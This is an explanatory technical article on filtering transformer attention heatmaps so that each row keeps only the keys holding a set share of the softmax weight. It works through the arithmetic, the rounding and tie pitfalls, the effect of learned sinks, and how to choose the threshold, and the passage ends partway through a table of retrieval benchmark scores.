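# Filtering attention heatmaps by cumulative softmax weight: how to find sparse patterns and how far to trust them

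## What an attention heatmap shows and what the filter does to it

An attention heatmap is a grid that shows how an attention head, one component of a language model, distributes weight over the tokens of a text. Tokens are the words and word fragments that the model splits its input into. The colour of each cell shows how much weight the head places on one token while processing another. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have many heads in each of their stacked layers, so a single text yields many heatmaps.

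Attention heatmaps are readable for short texts, but the heatmap for a text of 61,000 tokens has almost two billion cells, most of them so close to zero that the picture looks empty. A common way to show its structure is to keep only the smallest set of cells in each row that together hold a fixed share of the row's weight, often 95%, and leave the rest blank.

### Queries, keys and value vectors

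*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the formula behind these heatmaps. Inside a layer, the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. A head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. Queries and keys determine how much weight one token places on another. Each token contributes its value vector to the head's output in proportion to the weight it receives.

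To find the weights for one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can attend to. A dot product is a number that is larger the more two vectors point the same way. The head divides each of these scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key (64 in the original model). Then it applies softmax, which raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

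Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, the number of entries in each vector. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Large scores make softmax put nearly all the weight on one key, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the resulting tiny gradients would hinder training.

Stacking the queries, keys and value vectors of all tokens as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V reduces the calculation to two lines:

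P = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

O = PV

The heatmap shows P. Each row of P is an attention row, which holds the weights that one query gives to all the keys it can attend to. The matching row of O is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Softmax works on one row at a time and divides every entry by that row's total, so each row sums to 1. An attention row therefore has the form of a probability distribution over keys, and any group of its weights adds up to a share of the whole. Columns don't have to sum to 1, and if a thousand queries all give a large weight to the same key, that key's column total can be in the hundreds.

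Each attention heatmap shows one head in one layer for one text. ChatGLM2-6B, which *SampleAttention* (Zhu, Duan et al., 2024) used to study long prompts, has 28 layers of 32 heads each, so one prompt produces 896 heatmaps.

### Reading the triangle

A model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens. The head enforces this by setting the score of every forbidden pair to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, those pairs get no weight. The first query can attend only to its own key, which gets a weight of 1, and each later query can attend to one more key than the query before it. In a grid with queries down the side and keys across the top, the weights fill the lower-left triangle, including the main diagonal. For a text of n tokens, this triangle has n(n + 1)/2 cells, or 1.86 billion per head at 61,000 tokens.

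The triangle grows in two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces all its rows together, one for each prompt token's query. During decoding, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token adds a row at the bottom. The software stores old key and value vectors in the KV cache, which grows with each token, to avoid recomputing them at every step. *Model Tells You What to Discard* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the two stages prompt encoding and token generation.

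Each row shows where one query puts its weight, and each column shows which later queries put weight on one key. A diagonal contains pairs that are the same distance apart, such as every token and the token five places before it. *VSPrefill* (2026), which describes a method for speeding up prefill, uses i for the query's position and j for the key's, so a vertical line has a fixed j and a diagonal has a fixed i − j.

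Attention heatmaps of long inputs often show column stripes and local windows. A column stripe is a vertical line at a key that many queries attend to. A local window is a band along the main diagonal, where queries attend to the tokens just before them. Some stripes come from an attention sink, which is a token that receives a large share of weight from many queries regardless of the token's content. The sink is often the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes such tokens as uninformative and warns that they complicate interpretation.

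Papers also use the word "heatmap" for other grids, so the axes need checking before any of this applies. *HISA* (2026) presents a heatmap for DeepSeek-V3.2 with token position on the horizontal axis and layer on the vertical axis, all for the first output token of a coding task. A vertical line in that grid means that many layers weight the same token, but it doesn't show anything about other queries.

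### Why the raw map looks blank

The weights in a row sum to 1 however long the row is, so the average weight falls as the text grows. In the last row of a 61,000-token map, the average weight is 1/61,000, or about 0.000016.

Colour makes the problem worse because an ordinary image has only 256 levels per channel. On a linear scale from 0 to 1, any weight below about 0.002 gets the same colour as zero. The weights in a row sum to 1, so at most 510 cells can reach this threshold. In that last row, then, more than 99% of the cells must look empty, however the head distributes its weight.

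Real rows are also uneven. In the DeepSeek-V3.2 grid, *HISA* reports high weights in contiguous spans, such as blocks of code, and negligible weights elsewhere. These few bright spans are narrow in a heatmap tens of thousands of cells wide, so shrinking it to fit a page dims them by averaging them with their near-zero neighbours.

### The filter on four keys

The filter marks each cell as kept or not kept, instead of shading it by weight. In each row, it takes the keys in descending order of weight until their weights sum to at least the coverage threshold, α. The keys taken are the kept set, and their number is the kept count. The remaining keys are the tail, and they hold at most 1 − α of the row's weight.

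Suppose the fourth token of a text has scores, after division by √d, of 4.0, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.3 with the four keys it can attend to. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.614, 0.031, 0.050 and 0.305. With α at 0.95, the filter keeps key 1 (0.614), then key 4 (running total 0.919), then key 3 (0.969), and stops. The kept count is three, and the tail is key 2, with 3.1% of the weight.

The kept count depends on the shape of the row. A top-k filter, which keeps a fixed number of keys per row, lets the retained weight vary instead:

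| Shape of row | Weights on keys 1 to 4 | Kept count at α = 0.95 | Weight held by the top 2 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 0.960, 0.020, 0.010, 0.010 | 1 | 0.980 |
| The example above | 0.614, 0.031, 0.050, 0.305 | 3 | 0.919 |
| Nearly flat | 0.280, 0.260, 0.240, 0.220 | 4 | 0.540 |

A top-2 map would put two marks in each of the three rows, hiding the difference between a head that concentrates its weight and one that spreads it. The coverage filter shows that difference, but it fills in nearly the whole row when the weights are flat.

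### Where the rule comes from

The rule was used in text generation before it was applied to attention maps, and is known there as nucleus sampling or top-p sampling. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, traced incoherent output to the distribution's tail, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn too often. They proposed drawing only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. They argued against a fixed k for the reason given in the table. A small k makes the text bland when many continuations are reasonable, and a large k admits bad candidates when only one or two are. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language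 Models* (2026) describes nucleus sampling as the default in deployed chat systems.

The analogy applies only to the arithmetic. Nucleus sampling changes what the model writes, because it excludes tail tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities, whereas filtering a heatmap changes only the picture, after the model has already run with all its attention weights. Holtzman and colleagues also had evidence that the tail of the word distribution did harm, but that evidence doesn't apply to the tail of an attention row.

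Statisticians call the kept set a smallest covering region. O'Neill (2022), in *Smallest covering regions and highest density regions for discrete distributions*, defines it as the set with the fewest elements whose probability is at least 1 − α. (Here α is the share left outside the set, the reverse of its meaning as a coverage threshold.) A highest-density region is similar, but it contains every value whose density is above some cut-off. For discrete distributions the two can differ because of ties. Ten tosses of a fair coin give between three and seven heads with probability 0.89, so a 90% region needs one more value, and two heads and eight heads are equally probable. A smallest covering region can include either one, but a highest-density region must include both. Equal attention weights cause the same problem at the edge of a kept set.

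Counting the keys needed to reach a given share of attention goes back at least to *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* (2021), which reports the count for half of a row's weight in BERT and RoBERTa, two models from before the long-context era. In 2023, Ge and colleagues applied a 95% target to whole heads rather than rows. For each head, they chose whichever of five preset policies kept the fewest tokens while recovering 95% of the attention map. The policies ranged from keeping only special tokens, such as the one marking the start of the text, to keeping everything.

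The filter in its present form appears in an appendix to *SampleAttention* (2024), where Zhu and colleagues filtered full attention maps of a 61,000-token text row by row at α = 0.95 and found column stripes and local windows in most heads. In *Twilight*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave the rule its current name, top-p attention, and credited nucleus sampling for the idea. Their claim to be the first to bring top-p to attention weights may be fair for the name and for using the rule to set a budget during decoding, but *SampleAttention* had already used the row filter.

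### Two groups of users, two questions

Engineers want to know which cells a computer can skip, because the computation attention needs grows with the square of the text's length. Zhu and colleagues report that attention takes 1,555 seconds for a million-token prompt on one A100 graphics processor, over 90% of the wait for the first word of the answer. Lin and colleagues justify a threshold on summed weight by bounding the error. If the dropped keys hold at most 1 − p of the weight, the head's output changes by at most 1 − p times the size of the value matrix.

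A working system cannot apply the exact filter to a whole prompt, because it would first have to compute the full map, which is the work it is meant to avoid. *SampleAttention* computes about 5% of the rows and uses them to pick columns. *FlexPrefill* (2025) applies a cumulative threshold, which it calls γ, to blocks of cells in some heads and to whole vertical and diagonal lines in others.

A sparse-looking heatmap can mislead about how much of the cache can be dropped. *RefineKV* (Lian, Zhai and Liu, 2026) kept each query's heaviest keys until they made up 90% of its attention weight. On average, a query needed only 17.6% of the cache, with an error of about 10% in the attention output. But different queries kept different keys, which together covered 96.4% of the cache, so almost no key could be dropped for every query. The gap between 17.6% and 96.4% remained large after the researchers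 excluded each query's 64 most recent tokens.

Interpretability researchers study how a model reaches its output, and they use attention maps to see which tokens each head attends to. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) separated focused heads from broad ones, some of which put at most 10% of their weight on any single word. Most of this research uses short texts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) calls a full study at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge, so the maps of very long texts come mostly from people who were trying to make models faster.

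The filter returns a kept set for every row, including rows without structure, so anyone using a filtered map as evidence needs to check whether the pattern is real. If a head spreads its weight evenly, the filter at α = 0.95 keeps 95% of each row's keys, and which ones it drops depends only on how the sorting routine breaks ties. If the routine ranks earlier keys first, the filter drops the most recent keys in every row and leaves a wedge-shaped gap beside the diagonal, even though the model gave those keys the same weight as the others.

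Even a real pattern may not show what the model computes. The head's output is PV, but the map shows only P. A key with a large weight and a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the output, yet it looks the same on the filtered map as a key the answer depends on.

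## Filtering a row and measuring what is left

To filter a row, a program computes the full softmax, sorts the weights from largest to smallest while keeping track of each weight's key, and marks keys in that order until their total weight reaches α.

Take a row of eight keys, already sorted:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
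| Running total | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

At α = 0.90 the filter keeps five keys, because the four largest weights sum to only 0.89. At 0.95 it keeps six, and at 0.98 it keeps seven. Two keys of weight 0.02 tie for seventh place, so which of them appears on the map depends on the sorting routine.

### Why the heaviest keys come first

Taking the largest weights first keeps the fewest keys needed to reach α. Let the sorted weights be w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ, and let m be the first position at which the running total reaches α. In any set of k keys with k < m, the heaviest key weighs at most w₁, the second heaviest at most w₂, and so on, so the set's total weight is at most w₁ + … + wₖ. This sum is below α because k < m, so no set of fewer than m keys reaches α.

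The proof establishes how many keys are needed, but not which ones. At α = 0.90, the example row needs five keys, and swapping the fifth (0.04) for the sixth (0.03) still leaves a total weight of 0.92. Several sets of five keys therefore reach the threshold, and taking the heaviest keys first selects the set with the most weight.

### Searching for a cut-off instead of sorting

Sorting is inefficient on graphics processors, which work best when doing many simple operations in parallel. Twilight, by Lin and colleagues, instead searches for a cut-off such that the keys with weights at or above it hold just enough weight to reach the target. The search starts with a range from 0 to the largest weight in the row. Each step adds up the weights at or above the midpoint of the range. If the sum reaches the target, the lower end of the range moves up to the midpoint. Otherwise, the upper end moves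 down to it. The search stops when the weights still inside the range differ by less than a small tolerance.

On the eight-key row at α = 0.95, the first four midpoints of the search are 0.31, 0.155, 0.078 and 0.039. The weights above them sum to 0.62, 0.62, 0.84 and 0.93, all below 0.95. The fifth midpoint, 0.019, keeps the whole row, and the sixth, 0.029, keeps 0.96. The only weight between 0.029 and 0.039 is 0.03, so the search ends with the same six keys as the sort.

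At α = 0.98, the search keeps all eight keys while the sort keeps seven, because no cut-off can separate two equal weights.

The tolerance also matters in long rows. *SPARTA* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026), which presents a chip design for running language models on small devices, reports that Twilight uses a tolerance of 0.00001, which allows up to 17 passes over the row. The average weight in a row of 61,000 keys is about 0.000016, so in a flat row the search can stop early and keep more keys than it needs. SPARTA makes fewer passes. It groups the keys into 64 bins by score, adds up the bins from the heaviest down, and keeps every bin up to and including the one where the total crosses the target.

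Keeping a few extra keys does little harm when the aim is speed. But the extra keys inflate the kept count in a heatmap, so an exact sort is better for heatmaps.

### Ties and rounding

Low-precision arithmetic makes tied weights common in long rows. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 128 distinct values between each power of two and the next. If 20,000 keys have weights in one such interval, an average of about 156 keys share each value. The cutoff can then fall inside a large group of equal weights, and which of those keys appear depends on the sorting routine, as it does in a flat row.

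Rounding can also stop the running total from growing. Between 0.5 and 1, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/256, so once the total passes 0.5, adding a weight below 1/512 (about 0.002) doesn't change it. At most 512 of a row's keys can have weights of 1/512 or more, so in a long row the total may never reach α, and the filter then keeps every key.

The remedy is to compute the scores, the softmax and the running total in 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Converting only the finished weights does not remove the ties already in them. Even at 32 bits, the rounding errors from 61,000 additions could in the worst case add up to about 0.002, so 64 bits is safer for the running total. Rounding can also move the row's computed sum slightly away from 1, so it helps to compare the running total with α times that sum rather than α alone.

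Lin and colleagues point out that a top-k filter is less sensitive to these errors than a coverage filter, because it depends only on the order of the weights and not on their sizes. To reduce the work of estimating the weights, they store the keys at 4 bits per number, while some top-k methods use only one or two.

Some ties will remain at any precision, so the caption or the code should state the rule for handling them. Keeping every key that ties with the last key selected makes the map independent of the sorting routine, but slightly increases the kept count.

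### Measuring a whole map

Zhu and colleagues defined two measures for a whole map. Let M be a mask, which is a grid with a 1 for each kept cell and a 0 for each dropped one. The cumulative residual attention, or CRA, is the weight left in the row that keeps the least:

CRA(M) = minimum over rows i of Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ

They chose the minimum so that even the worst row keeps enough weight. With an average, a few rows could lose nearly all their weight without changing the score much.

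The sparsity degree is the largest share of the map that a mask can drop while its CRA stays at α or above. For a text of n tokens:

SD(α) = maximum over masks M of 1 − (number of kept cells) / (n²/2), subject to CRA(M) ≥ α

Finding this maximum looks hard, since a map of 61,000 tokens has an astronomical number of possible masks. But the problem splits into separate rows. The minimum over rows is at least α exactly when every row keeps at least α, so each row has its own condition, which doesn't depend on the others. The number of kept cells is the sum of the rows' kept counts. The best mask therefore keeps the fewest possible keys in each row, which is what the filter does. If mᵢ is the kept count of row i, then

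SD(α) = 1 − (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / (n²/2)

This also means that a program can filter one row, record the result and discard the weights before it starts on the next.

The formula divides by n²/2, although the triangle has n(n + 1)/2 cells. Keeping every cell therefore gives a sparsity degree of −1/n instead of 0. That is −25% for a text of four tokens and negligible for one of 61,000. Dividing by n(n + 1)/2 gives the correct value of 0.

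A sparsity degree (SD) is easier to picture as the average number of keys kept per row, which is (1 − SD) × n/2. For two randomly chosen heads of ChatGLM2-6B at 61,000 tokens and α = 0.95, Zhu and colleagues report sparsity degrees of 97.5% and 41.2%. The first head keeps an average of about 760 keys per row, and the second about 17,900.

The row filter meets its CRA target by construction, so CRA is more informative for other masks. Zhu and colleagues also tested masks made of whole columns plus a local window. Rows are not independent under such a mask, because keeping a column for one query keeps it for every later query. With the top 5% of columns, the CRA was 98.6% in one head of layer 13, 80.6% in another head of that layer, and 17.9% in a head of layer 0.

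Their working system adds up the sampled rows column by column and takes columns until they hold a share α of the combined total. This doesn't enforce the minimum, because a mask can meet the target while individual rows stay below α.

The paper also proves that, for any permitted error, some mask keeps the head's output within that error. The proof uses a mask of all 1s, which keeps the whole map and gives an error of zero. The theorem therefore holds for every attention map, even a perfectly flat one, so it does not guarantee sparsity. The evidence that these maps are sparse comes from the measured sparsity degrees.

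### Other filters on the same rows

The table compares the coverage filter with its alternatives on a peaked row and a flat row. The peaked row is the eight-key row, and the flat row has weights 0.14, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.11. For each filter, the table gives the number of keys kept and their total weight.

| Filter | Peaked row | Flat row |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, α = 0.90 | 5 keys, 0.93 | 8 keys, 1.00 |
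| Top-k, k = 5 | 5 keys, 0.93 | 5 keys, 0.65 |
| Fixed cut-off, weight of at least 0.10 | 2 keys, 0.76 | 8 keys, 1.00 |
| One threshold of 0.90 over both rows together | 3 keys, 0.84 | 8 keys, 1.00 |

As before, a fixed k that suits the peaked row loses much of the weight on the flat one.

A fixed cut-off has a different weakness, which gets worse as rows get longer. A cut-off of 0.0001 leaves a perfectly flat row blank once it has more than 10,000 keys, so later rows can disappear from the heatmap while early ones remain, even if the head follows the same pattern in both. *BLASST* (Yuan, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect with a cut-off relative to the highest score found so far in the row. Skipping 75% of the work in Llama-3.1-8B required a cut-off of about 0.0001 at 8,000 tokens but 0.00001 at 64,000. The paper therefore sets the cut-off in inverse proportion to the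 length of the text.

Applying one threshold to the whole map keeps the fewest cells, 11 in this example against 13 for the row filter. But the peaked row keeps only 0.84 of its weight, while the average over both rows is 0.92. The result is the same as using a fixed cut-off chosen to give the right total, so it has the same bias against long flat rows. It can be useful for finding where most of a map's weight lies, but a blank row doesn't mean that the query attended to nothing.

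How often a fixed budget fails in a real model depends on how much the heads differ. In the ternary model BitCPM-3B at 32,000 tokens, Zhou and colleagues found that the number of keys needed to reach 90% of the weight varied by three orders of magnitude. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026) also reports large differences between heads in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, averaged over six books.

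*Double-P* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a fixed budget fails. The model had to find a planted passage in 8,000 tokens of text, with a budget of 256 keys, the average number needed for 95% of the weight. More than 20% of heads still fell short of 95%. An average budget will be too small for some rows and too large for others, but the experiment shows that misses are frequent even with a well-chosen k.

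The paper's other figure is more dramatic but harder to interpret, so the 20% figure is better evidence about fixed budgets. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, 91.9% of samples fell short of 95% with a budget of 8,192 tokens, which the paper describes as the recommended setting for a method called Quest. Quest estimates which pages of 16 tokens matter instead of using exact weights, so some samples may have fallen short because of bad estimates. The paper also gives the average input for most LongBench tasks as 5,000 to 15,000 tokens, and a true budget of 8,192 would cover many such inputs completely.

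The masks from these speed-up methods are a poor substitute for a filtered map because they keep some tokens regardless of weight. In their experiments, Ni and colleagues always keep the first 4 tokens and the 64 most recent ones. *UniPrefill* (2026) always keeps the first tokens and the end of the prompt. On a heatmap, Ni and colleagues' rule alone would produce a column stripe and a local window, even if the head's weights contained neither.

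### What counts as the full weight

The threshold is a share of the row's total attention weight, which is 1 in an ordinary transformer but not in several recent models.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head in these two open-weight models, released in 2025, has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax, which allows it to attend to no token. This resembles Miller's off-by-one attention (2023), which adds a constant 1 to the denominator. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains that gpt-oss replaces the 1 with eˢ, where the model learns s during training. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with such a term. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same method and notes that it lets a head's total attention fall close to 0.

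The learned term, often called a sink, changes a row in a simple way. Let Z be the sum of e to the power of each key's score. An ordinary softmax divides by Z, and the modified one divides by Z + eˢ. Every weight in the row is therefore the ordinary weight multiplied by the same number:

g = Z / (Z + eˢ)

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this equivalence and notes that the ranking of the keys stays the same. The ratios between their weights also stay the same, and the row now sums to g.

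Suppose the eight-key row has g = 0.25. Its weights shrink to a quarter of their old values, starting with 0.155, 0.035 and 0.02, and the sink takes the remaining 0.75. A threshold of 0.95 could then mean any of the following:

- **95% of the weight on real keys.** The filter keeps six keys, as before.
- **95% of everything, with the sink as an extra key.** The sink and three real keys hold 0.96, so only three cells appear on the map.
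- **A sum of 0.95 over real keys.** The row never reaches it, and the filter keeps all eight keys or fails.

The first meaning is best for a heatmap because it gives the same kept set as an ordinary softmax, so maps from models with and without a sink are comparable. But it hides how active the head is, because a row with g = 0.01 can show as crisp a pattern as a row with g = 1. Showing g for each row in a strip beside the map solves this. Counting the sink as a key makes more sense for limiting the weight that a mask removes, since it can remove little from a row with a small g.

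Software can return these weights in different forms. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes gpt-oss as computing a softmax with the sink as an additional entry, then discarding that entry without rescaling the rest. A saved row may therefore include the sink's column and sum to 1, or omit it and sum to g. According to Hugging Face's *gpt oss* documentation, PyTorch's built-in attention function doesn't work for gpt-oss because applying the sink requires access to the scores before the softmax. Recomputing the weights with an ordinary softmax gives the correct kept sets but loses g.

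A learned sink is different from an attention sink at a real token, such as the first token of a text. That token is a key like any other, so its weight belongs in the total. A model with a learned sink can still have attention sinks at real tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that sinks in gpt-oss-20b alternate in strength from layer to layer, and suggested that this is because the first token is less accessible in some layers.

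In layers with a sliding window, the full weight and the sparsity degree should both be calculated over only the cells inside the window. In gpt-oss, for example, layers alternate between full attention and a window of 128 tokens. At 61,000 tokens, 128 keys per row make up about 0.4% of the triangle, so dividing by the whole triangle gives a sparsity degree above 99.5% even if the filter drops nothing. The band along the diagonal in these layers is also part of the model's design, and doesn't show that the head learned to prefer nearby tokens.

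DeepSeek-V4 also complicates the columns, because some of its layers compress each group of tokens into a single entry. In these layers, a small component called the lightning indexer selects a fixed number of entries for each query. Other layers compress much more heavily and skip the selection. Both kinds also let each query attend to a short window of recent, uncompressed tokens. In the smaller version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that read a cache compressed 128 to 1. At that ratio, a text of 61,000 tokens has about 477 compressed entries.

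For these layers, the full weight is the sum of the weights on the entries in the softmax, excluding the learned sink. Each column stands for an entry, which may represent many tokens. An entry's weight can't be divided exactly among its tokens, because the compression mixes them in different proportions for each number in the vector. Entries that the indexer rejected have no attention weight, so they don't belong in the tail. Computing weights for them would produce a map of attention that the model never used.

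The same caution applies to ordinary models that use a speed-up method. In long contexts, SPARTA first selects about a quarter of the cached pages as candidates, then keeps 90% of the candidates' weight. If the candidates hold 80% of the row's original weight, the final set holds only 72%.

### Marks or shades

A filtered map should normally be black and white, because thin stripes and windows stand out when every kept cell is equally visible. But the map then hides large differences in weight. In the eight-key row at α = 0.95, the first and sixth keys look the same, although one has about twenty times the weight of the other.

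Shading the kept cells by weight shows how their weights differ, but makes the lightest ones hard to see. A logarithmic colour scale helps, and the dropped cells need a colour outside that scale so that faint kept cells don't look like them. For models with attention windows or built-in selection, another separate colour should mark the cells that never entered the softmax.

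## Choosing the threshold

Raising α only adds cells to a filtered map, because the filter takes the keys of a row in the same order at every threshold. Each cell it draws at 0.90 is still there at 0.98. The choice of threshold therefore depends on whether the extra cells belong to the pattern or to the background.

Zhu and colleagues measured the average sparsity degree of ChatGLM2-6B at three thresholds, on 128K-token prompts that each hide one sentence in a long document. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

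| α | Sparsity degree | Cells drawn | Keys kept per row | Weight of the newly added cells, relative to an average cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.44% | 2.56% | about 1,640 | 35 times |
| 0.95 | 95.84% | 4.16% | about 2,660 | 3.1 times |
| 0.98 | 92.43% | 7.57% | about 4,840 | 0.9 times |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98 nearly triples the number of cells drawn, but the share of weight they hold rises only from 90% to 98%. The step from 0.95 to 0.98 adds 3.4% of the cells and 3% of the weight, so the added cells are, on average, slightly lighter than the average cell in the whole heatmap.

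Sparsity varies widely between heads, which the average doesn't show. At 90,000 tokens and α = 0.95, Zhu and colleagues found one head with a sparsity degree of 27.4% and another with 99.8%. The first head's map contains about 360 times as many cells as the second's. A few heads like the first can therefore account for most of the cells that a higher threshold adds, while the map of a sparse head hardly changes. The table also applies to only one text length, since the sparsity degree rises as texts get longer.

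### Task scores at different thresholds

One reason to prefer a threshold would be that the model works as well with the kept keys as with all of them. Zhu and colleagues tested this for their speed-up method, SampleAttention, on LongBench, on the 20 long-text reasoning tasks of BABILong, and on the hidden-sentence test:

| Setting | LongBench | BABILong | Hidden sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.80 | 820.30 | 27.28 | 2,130 |
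| α = 0.90 | 824.98 | 29.08 | 2,090 |
| α = 0.95 | 833.00 | 31.04 | 2,239 |
| α = 0.98 | 829.80 | 31.16 | 2,231 |
| Full attention | 837.40 | 30.20 | 2,235 |

The target was at least 99% of the full-attention score. Thresholds of 0.95 and 0.98 reach it on all three tests, while 0.80 and 0.90 miss it on all three. But scores don't rise steadily with the threshold. The hidden-sentence score is lower at 0.90 than at 0.80, the LongBench score is lower at 0.98 than at 0.95, and the two highest thresholds score higher than full attention on BABILong. Each setting has only one score, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

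The masks in this experiment also differ from the sets the exact filter keeps. SampleAttention picks columns using its sampled rows and adds a local window of 8% of the text's length. It chooses the share of columns from a coarse list, such as 1.25%, 2.5%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%, so a small change in α can leave one head's mask unchanged and double the number of columns in another's.

The window matters even more. It covers about 15% of the triangle at every α, whereas the exact filter keeps only about 4% at α = 0.95 and 128K tokens. Halving the window at α = 0.95 cut the LongBench score to 792.87, a bigger loss than lowering α to 0.80 caused. The scores support 0.95 for SampleAttention on this model, but they are weak evidence about which keys an exact filter can safely drop.

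*FlexPrefill* reports a finer sweep for Llama-3.1-8B on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks. The average score is 83.25 at a threshold of 0.60, 88.38 at 0.90, 89.18 at 0.95 and 89.34 at 0.97, compared with 88.70 for full attention. Scores barely change above 0.90, but at 128K tokens the method goes from 3.49 times as fast as full attention at 0.90 to 1.89 times as fast at 0.97. An engineer therefore has a reason to choose the lowest threshold that preserves the score, but a low threshold saves no attention computation for a heatmap, which needs the full softmax anyway.

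### Two ways a fixed threshold fails

*CRISP* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite failures of a fixed coverage threshold, α. Both occur because the sorted weights of many heads drop steeply. Attention sinks come first, sometimes with more than 90% of the weight, followed by a few keys with task-relevant information and then a long background of near-zero keys. If the sinks alone reach α, the filter stops before any informative key, which the paper calls sink-only collapse. If the sinks and informative keys together fall just short of α, the filter adds background keys to make up the difference, which the paper calls residual noise accumulation.

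Two rows of 103 keys show both problems:

| | Sink | Two informative keys | 100 background keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 0.96 | 0.015 and 0.010 | 0.00015 each |
| Row B | 0.70 | 0.14 and 0.10 | 0.0006 each |

At α = 0.95, the filter keeps only the sink in Row A. In Row B, the sink and the informative keys sum to 0.94, and the filter needs 17 background keys to supply the missing 0.01. Changing α fixes one row at the expense of the other:

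| Kept count at α = | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 37 |
| Row B | 2 | 3 | 20 | 70 | 87 |

The filter selects exactly the sink and the two informative keys when α is between 0.975 and 0.985 in Row A and between 0.84 and 0.94 in Row B, so no single threshold works for both rows.

The amount of background in a map follows from a short formula. Let s be the combined weight of the sink and the informative keys, and suppose the background is even. When α is above s, the filter draws this share of the background keys:

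(α − s) / (1 − s)

For Row B at α = 0.95, the share is one sixth. It would be one half if s were 0.90, and three quarters if s were 0.80. The formula gives an upper bound, because the filter takes the heaviest keys first and so reaches the threshold with fewer keys when the background is uneven.

If s stays the same as the text grows, the number of background keys drawn grows in proportion to the length. A row like Row B with 60,000 background keys would have 10,000 of them on the map. Nguyen and colleagues derive the same linear growth differently, by letting the text become so long that each background key weighs about 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. In that limit, the background holds nearly all the weight and the row no longer has a dominant sink. Holding s fixed avoids this problem, but whether s stays fixed in real heads has to be measured.

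*SpargeAttention2* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) independently describes sink-only collapse in models that generate video. In its example, a row has a sink of 0.6 followed by keys of 0.2 and 0.1, so a 60% threshold keeps only the sink. The paper also compares coverage and top-k filters that keep the same number of cells overall. On a map with peaked rows, the error in the head's output was 0.216 with the coverage filter and 0.166 with top-k. On a map with flat rows, coverage had the lower error, 0.373 compared with 0.415 for top-k. Both filters take the heaviest keys first, so they differ only in how they divide the cells among the rows. The comparison uses one map of each kind, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

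*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) gives some idea of how common very heavy sinks are. Across all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, sinks held 59.8% of the attention weight on 2,048-token passages from novels. In the median head, 3.8% of queries put at least 90% of their weight on sinks, and in a quarter of the heads at least 22.6% of queries did. These figures don't directly give the rate of collapse at α = 0.95, because the cut-off is 90% and Oskin counts many tokens as sinks, so the weight in such a row may be spread over several keys.

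### What retrieval scores add

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a higher threshold would solve the problem. They ran FlexPrefill at coverages of 0.95 and 0.97 and compared it with their own method, CRISP, which replaces the coverage threshold in heads whose attention is concentrated. The benchmarks included RULER, LongBench and InfiniteBench, with InfiniteBench inputs of up to 131K tokens. The last four rows are single retrieval tasks from LongBench and InfiniteBench.

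| Test and model | Coverage 0.95 | Coverage 0.97 | CRISP | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniteBench average, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 48.7 | 48.6 |
| InfiniteBench average, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.5 | 26.7 | 28.7 | 24.0 |
| RULER average, Llama-3.1-8B | 89.22 | 89.14 | 88.82 | 89.02 |
| Key-value retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8 | 48.4 | 61.6 | 62.6 |
| English passage retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 99.5 |
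| English passage retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 85.5 | 88.5 | 100.0 |
| Passkey retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4 | 37.0 | 50.3 | 0.3 |

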